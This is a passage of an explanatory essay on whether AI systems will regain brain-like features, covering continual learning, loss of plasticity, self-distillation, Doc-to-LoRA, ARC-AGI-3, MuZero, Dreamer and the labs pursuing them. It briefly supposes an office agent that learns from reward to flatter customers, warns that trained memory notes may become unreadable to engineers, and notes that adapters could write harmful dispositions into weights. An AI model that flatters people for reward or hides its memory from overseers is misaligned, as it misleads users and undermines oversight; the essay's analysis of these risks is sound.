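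Huang objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match real roads, and that most problems will never get such a team. This is reasonable, but it implies that simulation can work for companies that can afford the engineers, as the largest AI companies can. Javed's stronger argument is that an agent should build its own simulator from experience, because it can then correct the simulator when its predictions are wrong. Such an agent would need both a learned world model and continual learning.

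Like Byrnes, Sutton thinks that people don't imitate in the way a language model does. He extends the point to all animals, because their outputs are muscle movements and nobody can supply correct examples of those. When Huang pointed out that people learn mathematics at school, Sutton answered that school is a small and recent part of human learning, and that squirrels manage without it. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because squirrels don't learn mathematics, and the abilities people most want from AI are largely ones that humans pass on through language. Javed conceded more, agreeing that future agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience.

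The bitter lesson discourages engineers from copying the brain's details but encourages them to copy its most general feature, learning from experience. Sutton reaches this conclusion by asking which methods will scale. He treats animal learning as inspiration, not as a constraint, and in 2026 he was trying to do without the replay that made the Atari agent look so much like a brain. Defenders of language models can cite his essay too, since few methods have used computation so effectively.

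### What has come back since 2024

Reinforcement learning returned to the centre of AI as a way to train language models, using rewards that a program can check. The model attempts the same problem many times, writing out a long chain of reasoning each time, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made the method prominent. The model doesn't need human-written reasoning to copy, so in principle it can discover methods that appear in no text.

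This method depends on the imitation that came before it. A system can't learn from reward if it never succeeds, and a network with random weights would essentially never produce a valid proof. Byrnes illustrates this with an invented probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining by imitation made success common enough to reward. Learning from reward, the brain-like ingredient, was therefore added back to the least brain-like system that AI researchers had built.

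Language models also began to work as agents on long tasks, which requires them to keep track of what they have done. Developers have mostly met this need without continual learning, using methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, companies raced to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, after GPT-3 showed that models could learn from text in front of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. In 2020, researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant passages in an outside store and adds them to the model's input.

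One exception Javed mentioned is Cursor, a company that makes programming tools and updates the weights of some of its models with data from their users. He counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because the company makes one shared update from thousands of people's data. If a user wants to teach the model something particular to her own work, her data may be outweighed by everyone else's.

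The table compares four systems from different stages of this history.

| System | RL at the core | Continual learning | Planning with a learned world model | Built-in reward system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, 2013 | Yes | No; learning stopped after training | No | No; the reward was the game's score |
| MuZero, 2019 | Yes | No; learning stopped after training | Yes | No; the reward came from the game |
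| GPT-3, 2020 | No | No | No | No |
| Typical LLM agent, 2026 | Partly, after imitation | Rarely; mostly notes and longer context | Not as a separate part | No; the checker stays behind in training |

MuZero had more of the features in 2019 than the typical language-model agent had seven years later, but it could only play board games and Atari games. The general-purpose systems that worry alignment researchers have regained only part of one feature.

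Some of the people responsible for that recovery think it is not enough. Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, then left to found the company Core Automation. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he names continual learning as one of the last missing pieces and says OpenAI has become too commercial for this sort of fundamental research. He has a company to promote, but he also knows the limits of reward-trained models from working on them.

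### Who is paying for alternatives

Sutton and Javed announced their company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, which raised $20 million in 2022, according to The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive’s startup*. Sutton joined Keen in 2023, after DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he had helped lead, according to The Indian Express's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. In the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, which he presented at NeurIPS in 2025, he complained that AI had become a huge industry and that "to an extent it has lost its way".

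BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes Oak Lab's algorithms as learning in real time, without storing or replaying data. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, because keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will be about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. Javed thinks 2,000 watts is achievable now with the right algorithm, but nobody has shown it, and hardware may not keep improving that fast. The target also concerns energy, so Oak Lab could meet it without making an agent's motivation any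 more like an animal's.

Javed expects the lab to grow slowly at first, from a handful of people to two or three times that, because recruits must share an unusual view of the field.

David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, has much more funding. He led much of the work on DeepMind's game-playing systems, including AlphaGo and MuZero. In April 2025 he and Sutton published a paper on what they called the "Era of Experience", proposing agents that learn over months or years from their own experience and use world models to predict the results of their actions. Silver then left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed round ever in Europe. By September the company had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

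Two of the company's investors, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a "superlearner" that finds all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Silver explains why in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, comparing human data to a fossil fuel, which has provided a shortcut but will not last, and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. If the company succeeded, its agent would be the clearest counterexample yet to the difference premise, because its training would involve no imitation.

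However, City AM also reports that Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulated environments. This is a natural choice given Silver's success with games, but it is close to what Javed criticises, since somebody has to build the simulations. Sutton and his former student Silver seem to disagree about how much real-world experience an agent needs.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised about as much for a different design ($1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left to build world models and regards language models as a dead end. AMI is mainly committed to prediction, as his 2022 blueprint would suggest, so its systems could acquire a world model without having reward at their core.

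Safe Superintelligence fits the pattern less well. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024, and it announced $1 billion in funding that September. The Decoder describes its purpose as exploring approaches beyond large language models, but Sutskever has disclosed little about its methods. That a leading builder of language models wanted to look elsewhere isn't much evidence that he will arrive at a brain-like design. The Astera Institute, a California non-profit that has supported Byrnes's own research, approaches the question through neuroscience, which it funds alongside AI.

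These sums are large for companies without products but small for the AI industry. Ineffable and AMI have together raised about $2.1 billion, while OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, nearly nineteen times as much. New companies with no interest in the brain can also raise a billion dollars. In December 2026, UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* reported that Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, had raised more in its seed round than Ineffable had. Discovery Loop uses AI agents to improve its own models in thousands of automated cycles. Investors in 2026 were evidently willing to back famous researchers with many different ideas, so a billion-dollar round is better evidence of the founder's reputation than of the odds that his approach will win.

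Google and Nvidia are among Ineffable's investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The investment insures both firms against being wrong about language models, and part of it returns to them as sales.

### Features return when they pay

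Javed thinks the large companies do not lead this work because they are stuck in what mathematicians call a local minimum, a low point from which every small step leads uphill. A company that changed to his kind of algorithm would get worse results at first, which a company with a product to sell cannot accept. If he is right, the past decade makes brain-like methods look less promising than they are, because companies dropped or ignored anything that did not produce quick results. The new laboratories would then be important despite their small size, since their investors have agreed to wait. But the large companies might also be avoiding these methods because they have correctly judged them to be worse. Only results can show which explanation is right, and the following sections discuss the laboratories' early results alongside the features they concern.

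Engineers have taken up brain-like features when the features solved a problem they already had. Replay kept the Atari agent from forgetting. Reinforcement learning came back to language models once the models were good enough to succeed sometimes and programs could easily check the results. Engineers are now bringing back learning after deployment for the same reason. Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors, announced $110 million in November 2026 for AI that improves on the job. In its announcement, the company criticizes today's models as "frozen once training is done" and does not appeal to the brain. It promotes its system as a way for companies to get better results without paying for the most expensive model. The system changes instructions, tools and the choice of model, and it alters the models' own parameters only "where it pays off". A person approves every change.

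This makes the forecast more plausible for some features than for others. Continual learning and planning have obvious customers, such as businesses that want software to learn their procedures and robot makers whose machines encounter unfamiliar surroundings. Developers could add these features without any influence from neuroscience, and doing so would still weaken the difference premise.

There is no comparable customer demand yet for a built-in reward system. But an agent that keeps learning from reward while in use needs a source of reward, so a simple version would probably come with continual learning. The Asterisk essayist argues that neuroscience can still contribute to the choice of reward. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two and barely explored the third. He may be right, but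 in the history he recounts, engineers took ideas from the brain mainly when those ideas improved performance. A reward function that makes an agent care about people might not improve anything companies currently measure.

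## Will AI systems keep learning after they are deployed?

Continual learning probably has the most obvious commercial demand of the four features, but people use the term for three different things. An agent can keep notes while its weights stay fixed, a developer can retrain the model every few months and release a new version, or the system can change its own weights while it works. Brains learn in the third way, and AI systems that did the same would do the most to weaken the disanalogy objection.

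### Notes, new releases and changing weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that AI agents could keep learning by writing notes. After each task, an agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context window, such as a company's preference for messages in German. It also writes longer documentation to look up when needed. The post uses invented figures to illustrate how long this could last. A model with a million-token window sets aside 500,000 tokens for the current task and 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the space runs out after 50 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and may have a longer window.

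Under this plan, an agent keeps notes on what it learns about a particular workplace, and periodic retraining makes the agent more intelligent. If developers released a retrained version every day or every hour, the combination would be hard to distinguish from learning on the job.

Brains keep changing their connections as they work. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex adjusts more gradually. People keep notes too, but if a person rereads her notes after a year in a new career, her brain will have changed since she wrote them.

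This difference matters to motivation because an agent's weights store what it has learned to want as well as what it knows. Suppose a company rewards an office agent whenever a customer marks a complaint as resolved. If the agent's weights are fixed, it may record in its notes that flattery works, but it will value flattery no more on the hundredth day than on the first. If the agent learns from reward during use, it can come to value flattery for its own sake, as Byrnes's jobseeker did with spell-checking. It might then flatter customers who have no complaint.

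Notes can also change an agent's behaviour, but an engineer can read a note and delete it. That advantage may shrink. The post proposes training models to write useful memories and penalising long ones, and acknowledges that this could lead to dense text that people struggle to read. Engineers already cannot read weights the way they read notes. The computer scientist Yejin Choi shares Byrnes's concern about testing such models and raised it at Davos in January 2026, according to Transformer.

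### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Engineers have mostly avoided changing weights during use because neural networks learn badly that way. The better-known problem is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores each piece of knowledge across many weights, and each weight helps to store many pieces. Training on new data changes the weights to reduce errors on those data, and nothing protects the old knowledge unless the old data are included too. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still suffer from it. Developers usually work around it by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of new ones.

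The other problem, loss of plasticity, is that a network trained for long enough gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of easy tasks. They paired up classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so that a network might first learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. ImageNet's thousand classes give about half a million pairs. The tasks were about equally hard, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

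The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings they did worse. A well-tuned network typically improved for a while before it declined.

The problem also appeared in reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers trained a simulated ant with eight joints to walk forwards, using a standard RL algorithm that developers also use on language models. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its world changed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An RL agent's experience changes whenever its behaviour does, so it can face a continual-learning problem even in an unchanging world.

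Most units (artificial neurons) in the failing networks had become dormant, and the weights had grown steadily. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the ordinary way but also resets a tiny proportion of its least-used units at each step, giving them new random incoming weights like those they had at the start. A reset unit's outgoing connections begin at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The network therefore always has some untrained units available. With this change, networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the researchers tested them, and the ant kept walking. Penalizing large weights, a simpler remedy, also helped in many cases, but some popular training techniques made the problem worse.

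Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars and a systematic study needs thousands of runs. Later work on language models has concentrated on forgetting, mostly with short sequences of tasks. The 2026 studies discussed below used between three and six stages. The ImageNet networks were often still improving that early, so tests this short could easily miss a loss of plasticity. Sutton has made learning that never stops the purpose of Oak Lab, but whether a very large language model could learn for years without losing its ability to learn remains unknown.

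### Language models that change their weights

Researchers made considerable progress on forgetting in 2026. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses language models' ability to adapt well to examples in their context. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The model therefore learns from text in its own style, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the expert's exact words.

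Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer y to question x, given the expert's demonstration c:

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer. If that probability is 0.2 without the demonstration and 0.6 with it, the reward is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the demonstration makes an answer less likely, the reward is negative. So the model is rewarded for answering as it would have if it had seen the expert's demonstration.

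The researchers taught a model with 7 billion parameters three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's performance on each skill dropped once it started learning the next. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills. The researchers also tested whether it could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training ended. With self-distillation, the model answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. This suggests that the model had connected the new facts to others, not just memorised answers.

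The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, still causes some forgetting, and works poorly on small models, which are worse at learning from examples in context. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives theoretical support for the general idea. It proves, under its assumptions, that a student trained by self-distillation can still generate its correct solutions to earlier tasks, while fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions overwrites old knowledge that conflicts with the new.

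Self-distillation still needs a training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, tried to make the change almost instant. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's large weight matrices alone and adds a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, to some of them. A rank-8 correction to a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix needs only 32,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in the matrix itself. Engineers can already train such a correction, called an adapter, so that a model answers questions about a document without having it in context, but this takes from under a minute to several minutes per document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network on many documents to produce the adapter directly.

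On questions that require combining facts from a long text, the adapted model scored about 86% as well as the same model did when given the text, and producing the adapter took 0.2 seconds. The usual kind of training, with 25 practice questions per document, reached 75% and took nearly eight minutes. In a simpler test, the adapted model almost always recalled a four-digit number hidden in documents of up to 40,000 tokens, about five times what it could read at once, although the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

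The document can contain instructions as well as facts. Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, as prime candidates for storing in weights this way. A method that writes knowledge into weights in a fifth of a second could therefore also write dispositions, including harmful ones if someone supplied the wrong document.

Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Internalizer*, a report on their own company's system, which produces adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times as many as in earlier work. After adapting to a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of its tokens, given the correct text up to each point. Without the adapter it predicted 63.4%, since much of any text is predictable. This tests recall and doesn't show whether the model can reason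 with what it has stored. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job, with an agent that repeatedly updates its weights through adapters as a supervisor gives it feedback in words.

Google's researchers changed the network itself. Their Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which followed in November 2025, was inspired by fast and slow brain waves. Some layers change immediately in response to new information, while others change slowly, which preserves what the network already knows. According to the publication Transformer, a model built this way, called HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. However, it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings.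 Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his results were enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought Nested Learning probably just made the model forget a little less.

Most of these methods learn from text rather than from the results of the agent's own actions. An adapter stores a document whether or not it helped the agent, and Titans updates its memory in response to surprise, regardless of reward. The implicit reward in self-distillation comes from the model's own reading of a demonstration, so the model can't learn from it that the expert was wrong. A language model with these additions would keep learning during use, as a brain does, but its wants would change mainly because of what it read. Research on how animals come to want things that were followed by reward would apply to it only loosely.

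### Which kinds of change need new weights?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, directly compares written notes with weight changes. The researchers tested eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same sequences of tasks. Two methods left the weights alone and rewrote the model's instructions or kept a written playbook. The others included ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning on checked answers, and two ways of compressing context. The results depended on what changed between stages.

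| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated skills, one after another | Self-distillation, the only method to end at or above its starting score on all three | Rewriting instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of it at the next stage |
| Facts in monthly copies of Wikipedia | RL on checked answers learned changed facts without losing the others | Self-distillation roughly halved its score on facts that had not changed |
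| Weak clues in company filings about whether the share price would rise | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, from about 50% | RL and the written methods got worse on future years |
| Chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the last | Both a written playbook and fine-tuning beat the untrained models | Every system came close to zero on chains of ten steps |

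The researchers concluded that written methods alone were insufficient in most of these settings. The methods adapted quickly to new material but tended to overwrite instructions needed for earlier tasks, much as training overwrites a network's weights. The email result is more favourable to notes. On three-step chains, a playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

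Self-distillation may have done poorly on changed facts partly because of how the researchers implemented it. In the original method, the teacher is given the expert's answer. Here the teacher was the model from the end of the previous stage, which had not learned the new fact, so training pulled the student back towards its old answer. The researchers also used only one, fairly small model, and they caution against treating their results as a definitive ranking. Larger models are better at writing and using notes, which might narrow the gap.

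Reinforcement learning did best when each answer was clearly right or wrong, and did badly when the reward was noisy. Most workplaces give noisy feedback, so a company that wants its agents to learn on the job might reasonably choose self-distillation. If so, continual learning could reach the market without reward becoming any more central to how AI systems learn than it is now.

### Can a frozen model learn something really new?

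Byrnes thinks that notes and long context don't do most of what learning does. In March 2026 he argued that a model with fixed weights can't acquire continual learning by imitating learners. He uses "continual learning" to mean gaining new ways of thinking and building on them for years, as a teenager does while becoming an expert, rather than just keeping track of information.

Byrnes gives the example of DeepMind's Atari agent. Suppose engineers record the agent as it learns to play Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement, and train a transformer to predict each move in the recording. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. With more training, the original agent might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the recording. Byrnes doubts that the transformer ever would, because the agent improves by changing its weights over millions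 of steps, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and find the learning algorithm that produced the recording it imitates. Training a transformer only searches possible settings of its weights, and Byrnes thinks no setting comes close to running a different large learning algorithm for millions of steps. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates, and so perhaps a minute of human learning.

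One commenter cited research in which transformers with frozen weights, trained on recordings of RL agents, appeared to keep learning. Byrnes replied that the graphs did not show a transformer outperforming the best play it had seen in training. The commenter agreed about one graph but still thought transformers in this line of work had adapted to tasks unlike those in their training.

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, engineers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training the model, they put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

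Byrnes attributes this to how transformers compute. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass information can't move from a later layer to an earlier one. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. The network must therefore work out each idea in a later layer than the one it depends on, and Byrnes thinks it will run out of layers. A student with the same textbooks would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read, and sentences that had baffled her would become easy.

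Another commenter replied that generated text removes the limit. A model can work something out in its late layers, write it down, and read it with its early layers on later passes, as reasoning models already do. The number of steps it can take in sequence then depends on how much it writes rather than on how many layers it has.

Suppose, for illustration, that understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes 300 sequential steps and that a network has 100 layers. In the commenter's proposal, the model does 80 steps, writes down the result, and continues from there. This works if reading the result takes far fewer layers than deriving it did, which Byrnes denies. The textbook probably already contains the sentence the model would write, such as "a matrix is a linear transformation", and that sentence helps only if the model already understands "linear transformation". The weights are the same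 on each new pass, so the model can't understand its notes any better than it understood the textbook.

The commenter answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to look for a better explanation when one fails. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning concepts as deep as those of linear algebra, because plenty of easy gains can still be made in the field with concepts that models already have.

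Writing lets reasoning models take more steps when they already understand the words, but this doesn't show that writing can give a model concepts it lacks. Byrnes's experiment would test whether it can. He said that nobody had run it, and apparently nobody has since. It would be expensive, because engineers would have to train a capable model from scratch on filtered data. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because linear algebra underlies much of modern physics, statistics and computer science, and a model trained without any of these might fail only because it was worse overall.

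Byrnes allows that engineers may build continual learning out of a language model, but he says the learning would then come from a program that gathers data and updates the weights, not from imitation. In the same discussion he called Doc-to-LoRA a cool idea that falls short of real continual learning, and predicted that a closed group of language models training themselves on their own output would never develop useful new concepts. If he is right about frozen models, companies that want agents to master new fields will need to change weights during use, which supports the forecast, though they can go much longer without doing so if his critic is right.

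### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

Of the well-known benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing how well a system can learn without changing its weights. It puts the system into small, game-like environments without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice, using a different harness each time. A harness is the software that decides what a model sees and how it acts. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

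Both scores came from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap reflects how the harness handled context, not anything the model learned in between. A frozen model with well-managed context can evidently learn an unfamiliar small world almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that a system can learn new things from experience without changing its weights. It also shows that a poor harness can make a model look much worse at learning than it is.

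But the test is weak evidence about linear algebra. People can solve every environment by playing, so none of them requires the weeks of accumulated understanding that Byrnes has in mind. The test also doesn't measure what an agent retains over months of work, when new lessons must build on old ones and the notes outgrow the context window. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for a system with changing weights to do better. For motivation, the result supports the objection more than the forecast, because companies have less reason to build agents whose wants can change during use if managing context is enough for the jobs they care about.

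### How the predictions have fared

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Sutskever later agreed that the problem was important. In August Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

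Some observers quoted by Transformer thought the problem mattered less than either side believed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a new algorithm. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change to the algorithms and estimated that the solution was three to five big papers away.

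If solving the problem means changing weights during use, Patel's doubts had held up better than Douglas's prediction by late 2026. The published methods worked on short sequences of tasks or single documents, and mostly on small models. If well-managed notes also count as a solution, Amodei's more cautious remark looks reasonable, since Astra's result suggests that one part of the problem was easier than it seemed. Neither Amodei nor Douglas specified which kind of solution they meant, so Douglas was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Lambert's position on usefulness now looks somewhat stronger, because frozen models have kept improving.

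The forecast would become considerably more likely if a major company released a general-purpose agent whose weights changed as each customer used it, and if that agent, after several hundred tasks, outperformed the same model equipped with good notes. The agent would also have to keep its old skills and continue learning new ones as quickly as it did at the start. Testers could then delete all its notes. If its new skills and preferences both survived, the agent would have changed as brains do.

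## Will AI systems plan with learned models of the world?

An agent whose weights changed every day could still act entirely from habit, repeating whatever had worked before. The salt-deprived rats apparently went beyond habit, and the forecast is that AI agents will too, by predicting the results of several options and comparing them. World models became popular in 2026, which seems to support the forecast, but researchers use the term for three different things.

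### Three uses of the term

The three uses differ in what happens to the model's predictions.

- A training simulator generates artificial experience for a learner, which leaves the simulator behind when it starts work.
- A planning model sits inside the agent, and the agent consults it whenever it chooses an action.
- Implicit knowledge is whatever a language model has absorbed about how the world works. No separate part of the network is devoted to it.

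Only a planning model matches the brain-like design. An agent has a planning model if, after training, deleting its ability to predict the future would change the actions it chooses. An agent that only practised in a simulator would act as before, and a language model has no separate predictive part to delete.

### How MuZero looks ahead

DeepMind's MuZero passes this test. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned moves in Go, chess and shogi using rules that its programmers supplied. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), instead plans with a model that it learns. It chooses each move as follows.

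1. One network turns the board, or the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. Nothing happens in the real game.
3. A third network looks at the predicted state and estimates which actions are promising there and how much reward will follow.
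4. The program repeats the second and third steps many times, building a tree of possible futures and spending most of its effort on the better branches. It runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.
5. The agent usually takes the action that the search explored most, observes what really happens, and starts again.

Suppose moving left in a maze game earns 10 points and leads to a position worth 20, while moving right earns nothing at first, then 50 points on the next move, and leads to a position worth 40. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9, left is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, and right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.81 × 40 = 77.4. An agent that considered only the immediate points would move left, but looking two steps ahead would lead it to move right.

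MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to reproduce the screen image, so it can leave out scenery that doesn't affect the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games without being given the rules, and it beat the previous best Atari agent, which had no model, in 42 of 57 games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search after training. In Go, MuZero benefited from up to ten seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to no lookahead. The researchers suggest that its network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. When they removed both the model and the search from training on Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned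 more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Planning therefore helped the agent learn, even in games where it hardly needed to plan after training.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives MuZero a chapter and lists descendants such as EfficientZero, which learns from far less play, and Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance events that the original model could not represent. These systems are still mainly specialized for games and control problems.

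### Dreamer practises in advance

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner has developed since 2019, use a world model differently. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. One network learns to predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. A second network, the actor, then learns to act from sequences of 16 predicted steps, while a critic estimates the reward after those steps. With a single configuration, the agent outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons.

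During actual play, however, Dreamer samples its moves from the actor "without lookahead planning". The actor reads the world model's summary of the present situation, so deleting the whole model would leave the actor without that input. But deleting only the parts that predict the future would not change its next move. By the test above, Dreamer's model is a training simulator, and using it is more like rehearsing a skill than deliberating about what to do. It is an unusual simulator because the agent builds it from its own experience.

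Dreamer 4 uses a much larger simulator. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid contractors playing Minecraft. The agent first learned to predict the video, then to copy the players, and finally practised in game footage it predicted itself. It never played the real game until testing. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of 1,000 test games, each an hour long, but no earlier agent had found one after learning from recordings alone. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

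Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft was also good enough for human testers to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 in its best rival. But the simulation's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so it can't reliably keep track of anything that has been out of view for longer.

### Simulators without a planner

Developers have a reason to want training simulators. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to better agents is now the time and resources that interaction takes, rather than the learning algorithm. Robots can only practise in real time, training a machine-learning model can take days, and a scientific experiment can take months to confirm. An agent that practises in a learned simulator avoids much of this burden. This is a reason to use a simulator in training, but not to keep it inside the finished agent.

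Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can explore in real time. Hafner and colleagues point out that it accepts only camera movements and one generic "interact" button, and that video models of this kind still struggle with the precise physics of objects. DeepMind has also developed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games using a keyboard and mouse, and based its second version on the Gemini language model. The company has tested SIMA in Genie's worlds. By DeepMind's description, SIMA acts in these worlds without using Genie to predict the results of alternative moves, so Genie serves as a training simulator and SIMA relies on Gemini's implicit knowledge.

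Induction Labs, a start-up, has built a world model of a computer terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports that the company lets a model explore the terminal and uses the experience as training data. The company claims that exploration reached up to five times as many different states as a fixed strategy, and that a world model trained only on this experience beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, a test of terminal simulation.

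Both figures come from the company. The claim about self-generated data covers one training stage, so the model may have started with ordinary pretraining on human text. The benchmark measures how well a model predicts a terminal's responses, not how well it gets work done with one. If the results hold up, they show that a system can gather its own data for a simulator, but they don't show an agent planning with the simulator.

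### LeCun's joint-embedding models

The most active work on planning models in 2026 follows LeCun's proposed design. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. Like MuZero's model, a JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, but it usually trains without the rewards that MuZero's model learns from.

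To use one, an experimenter supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position. The planner tries out candidate sequences of actions in the model and scores each by its distance from the goal:

cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted embedding and z_goal is the embedding of the goal picture. The agent starts the sequence of actions that minimizes the objective and replans as it goes.

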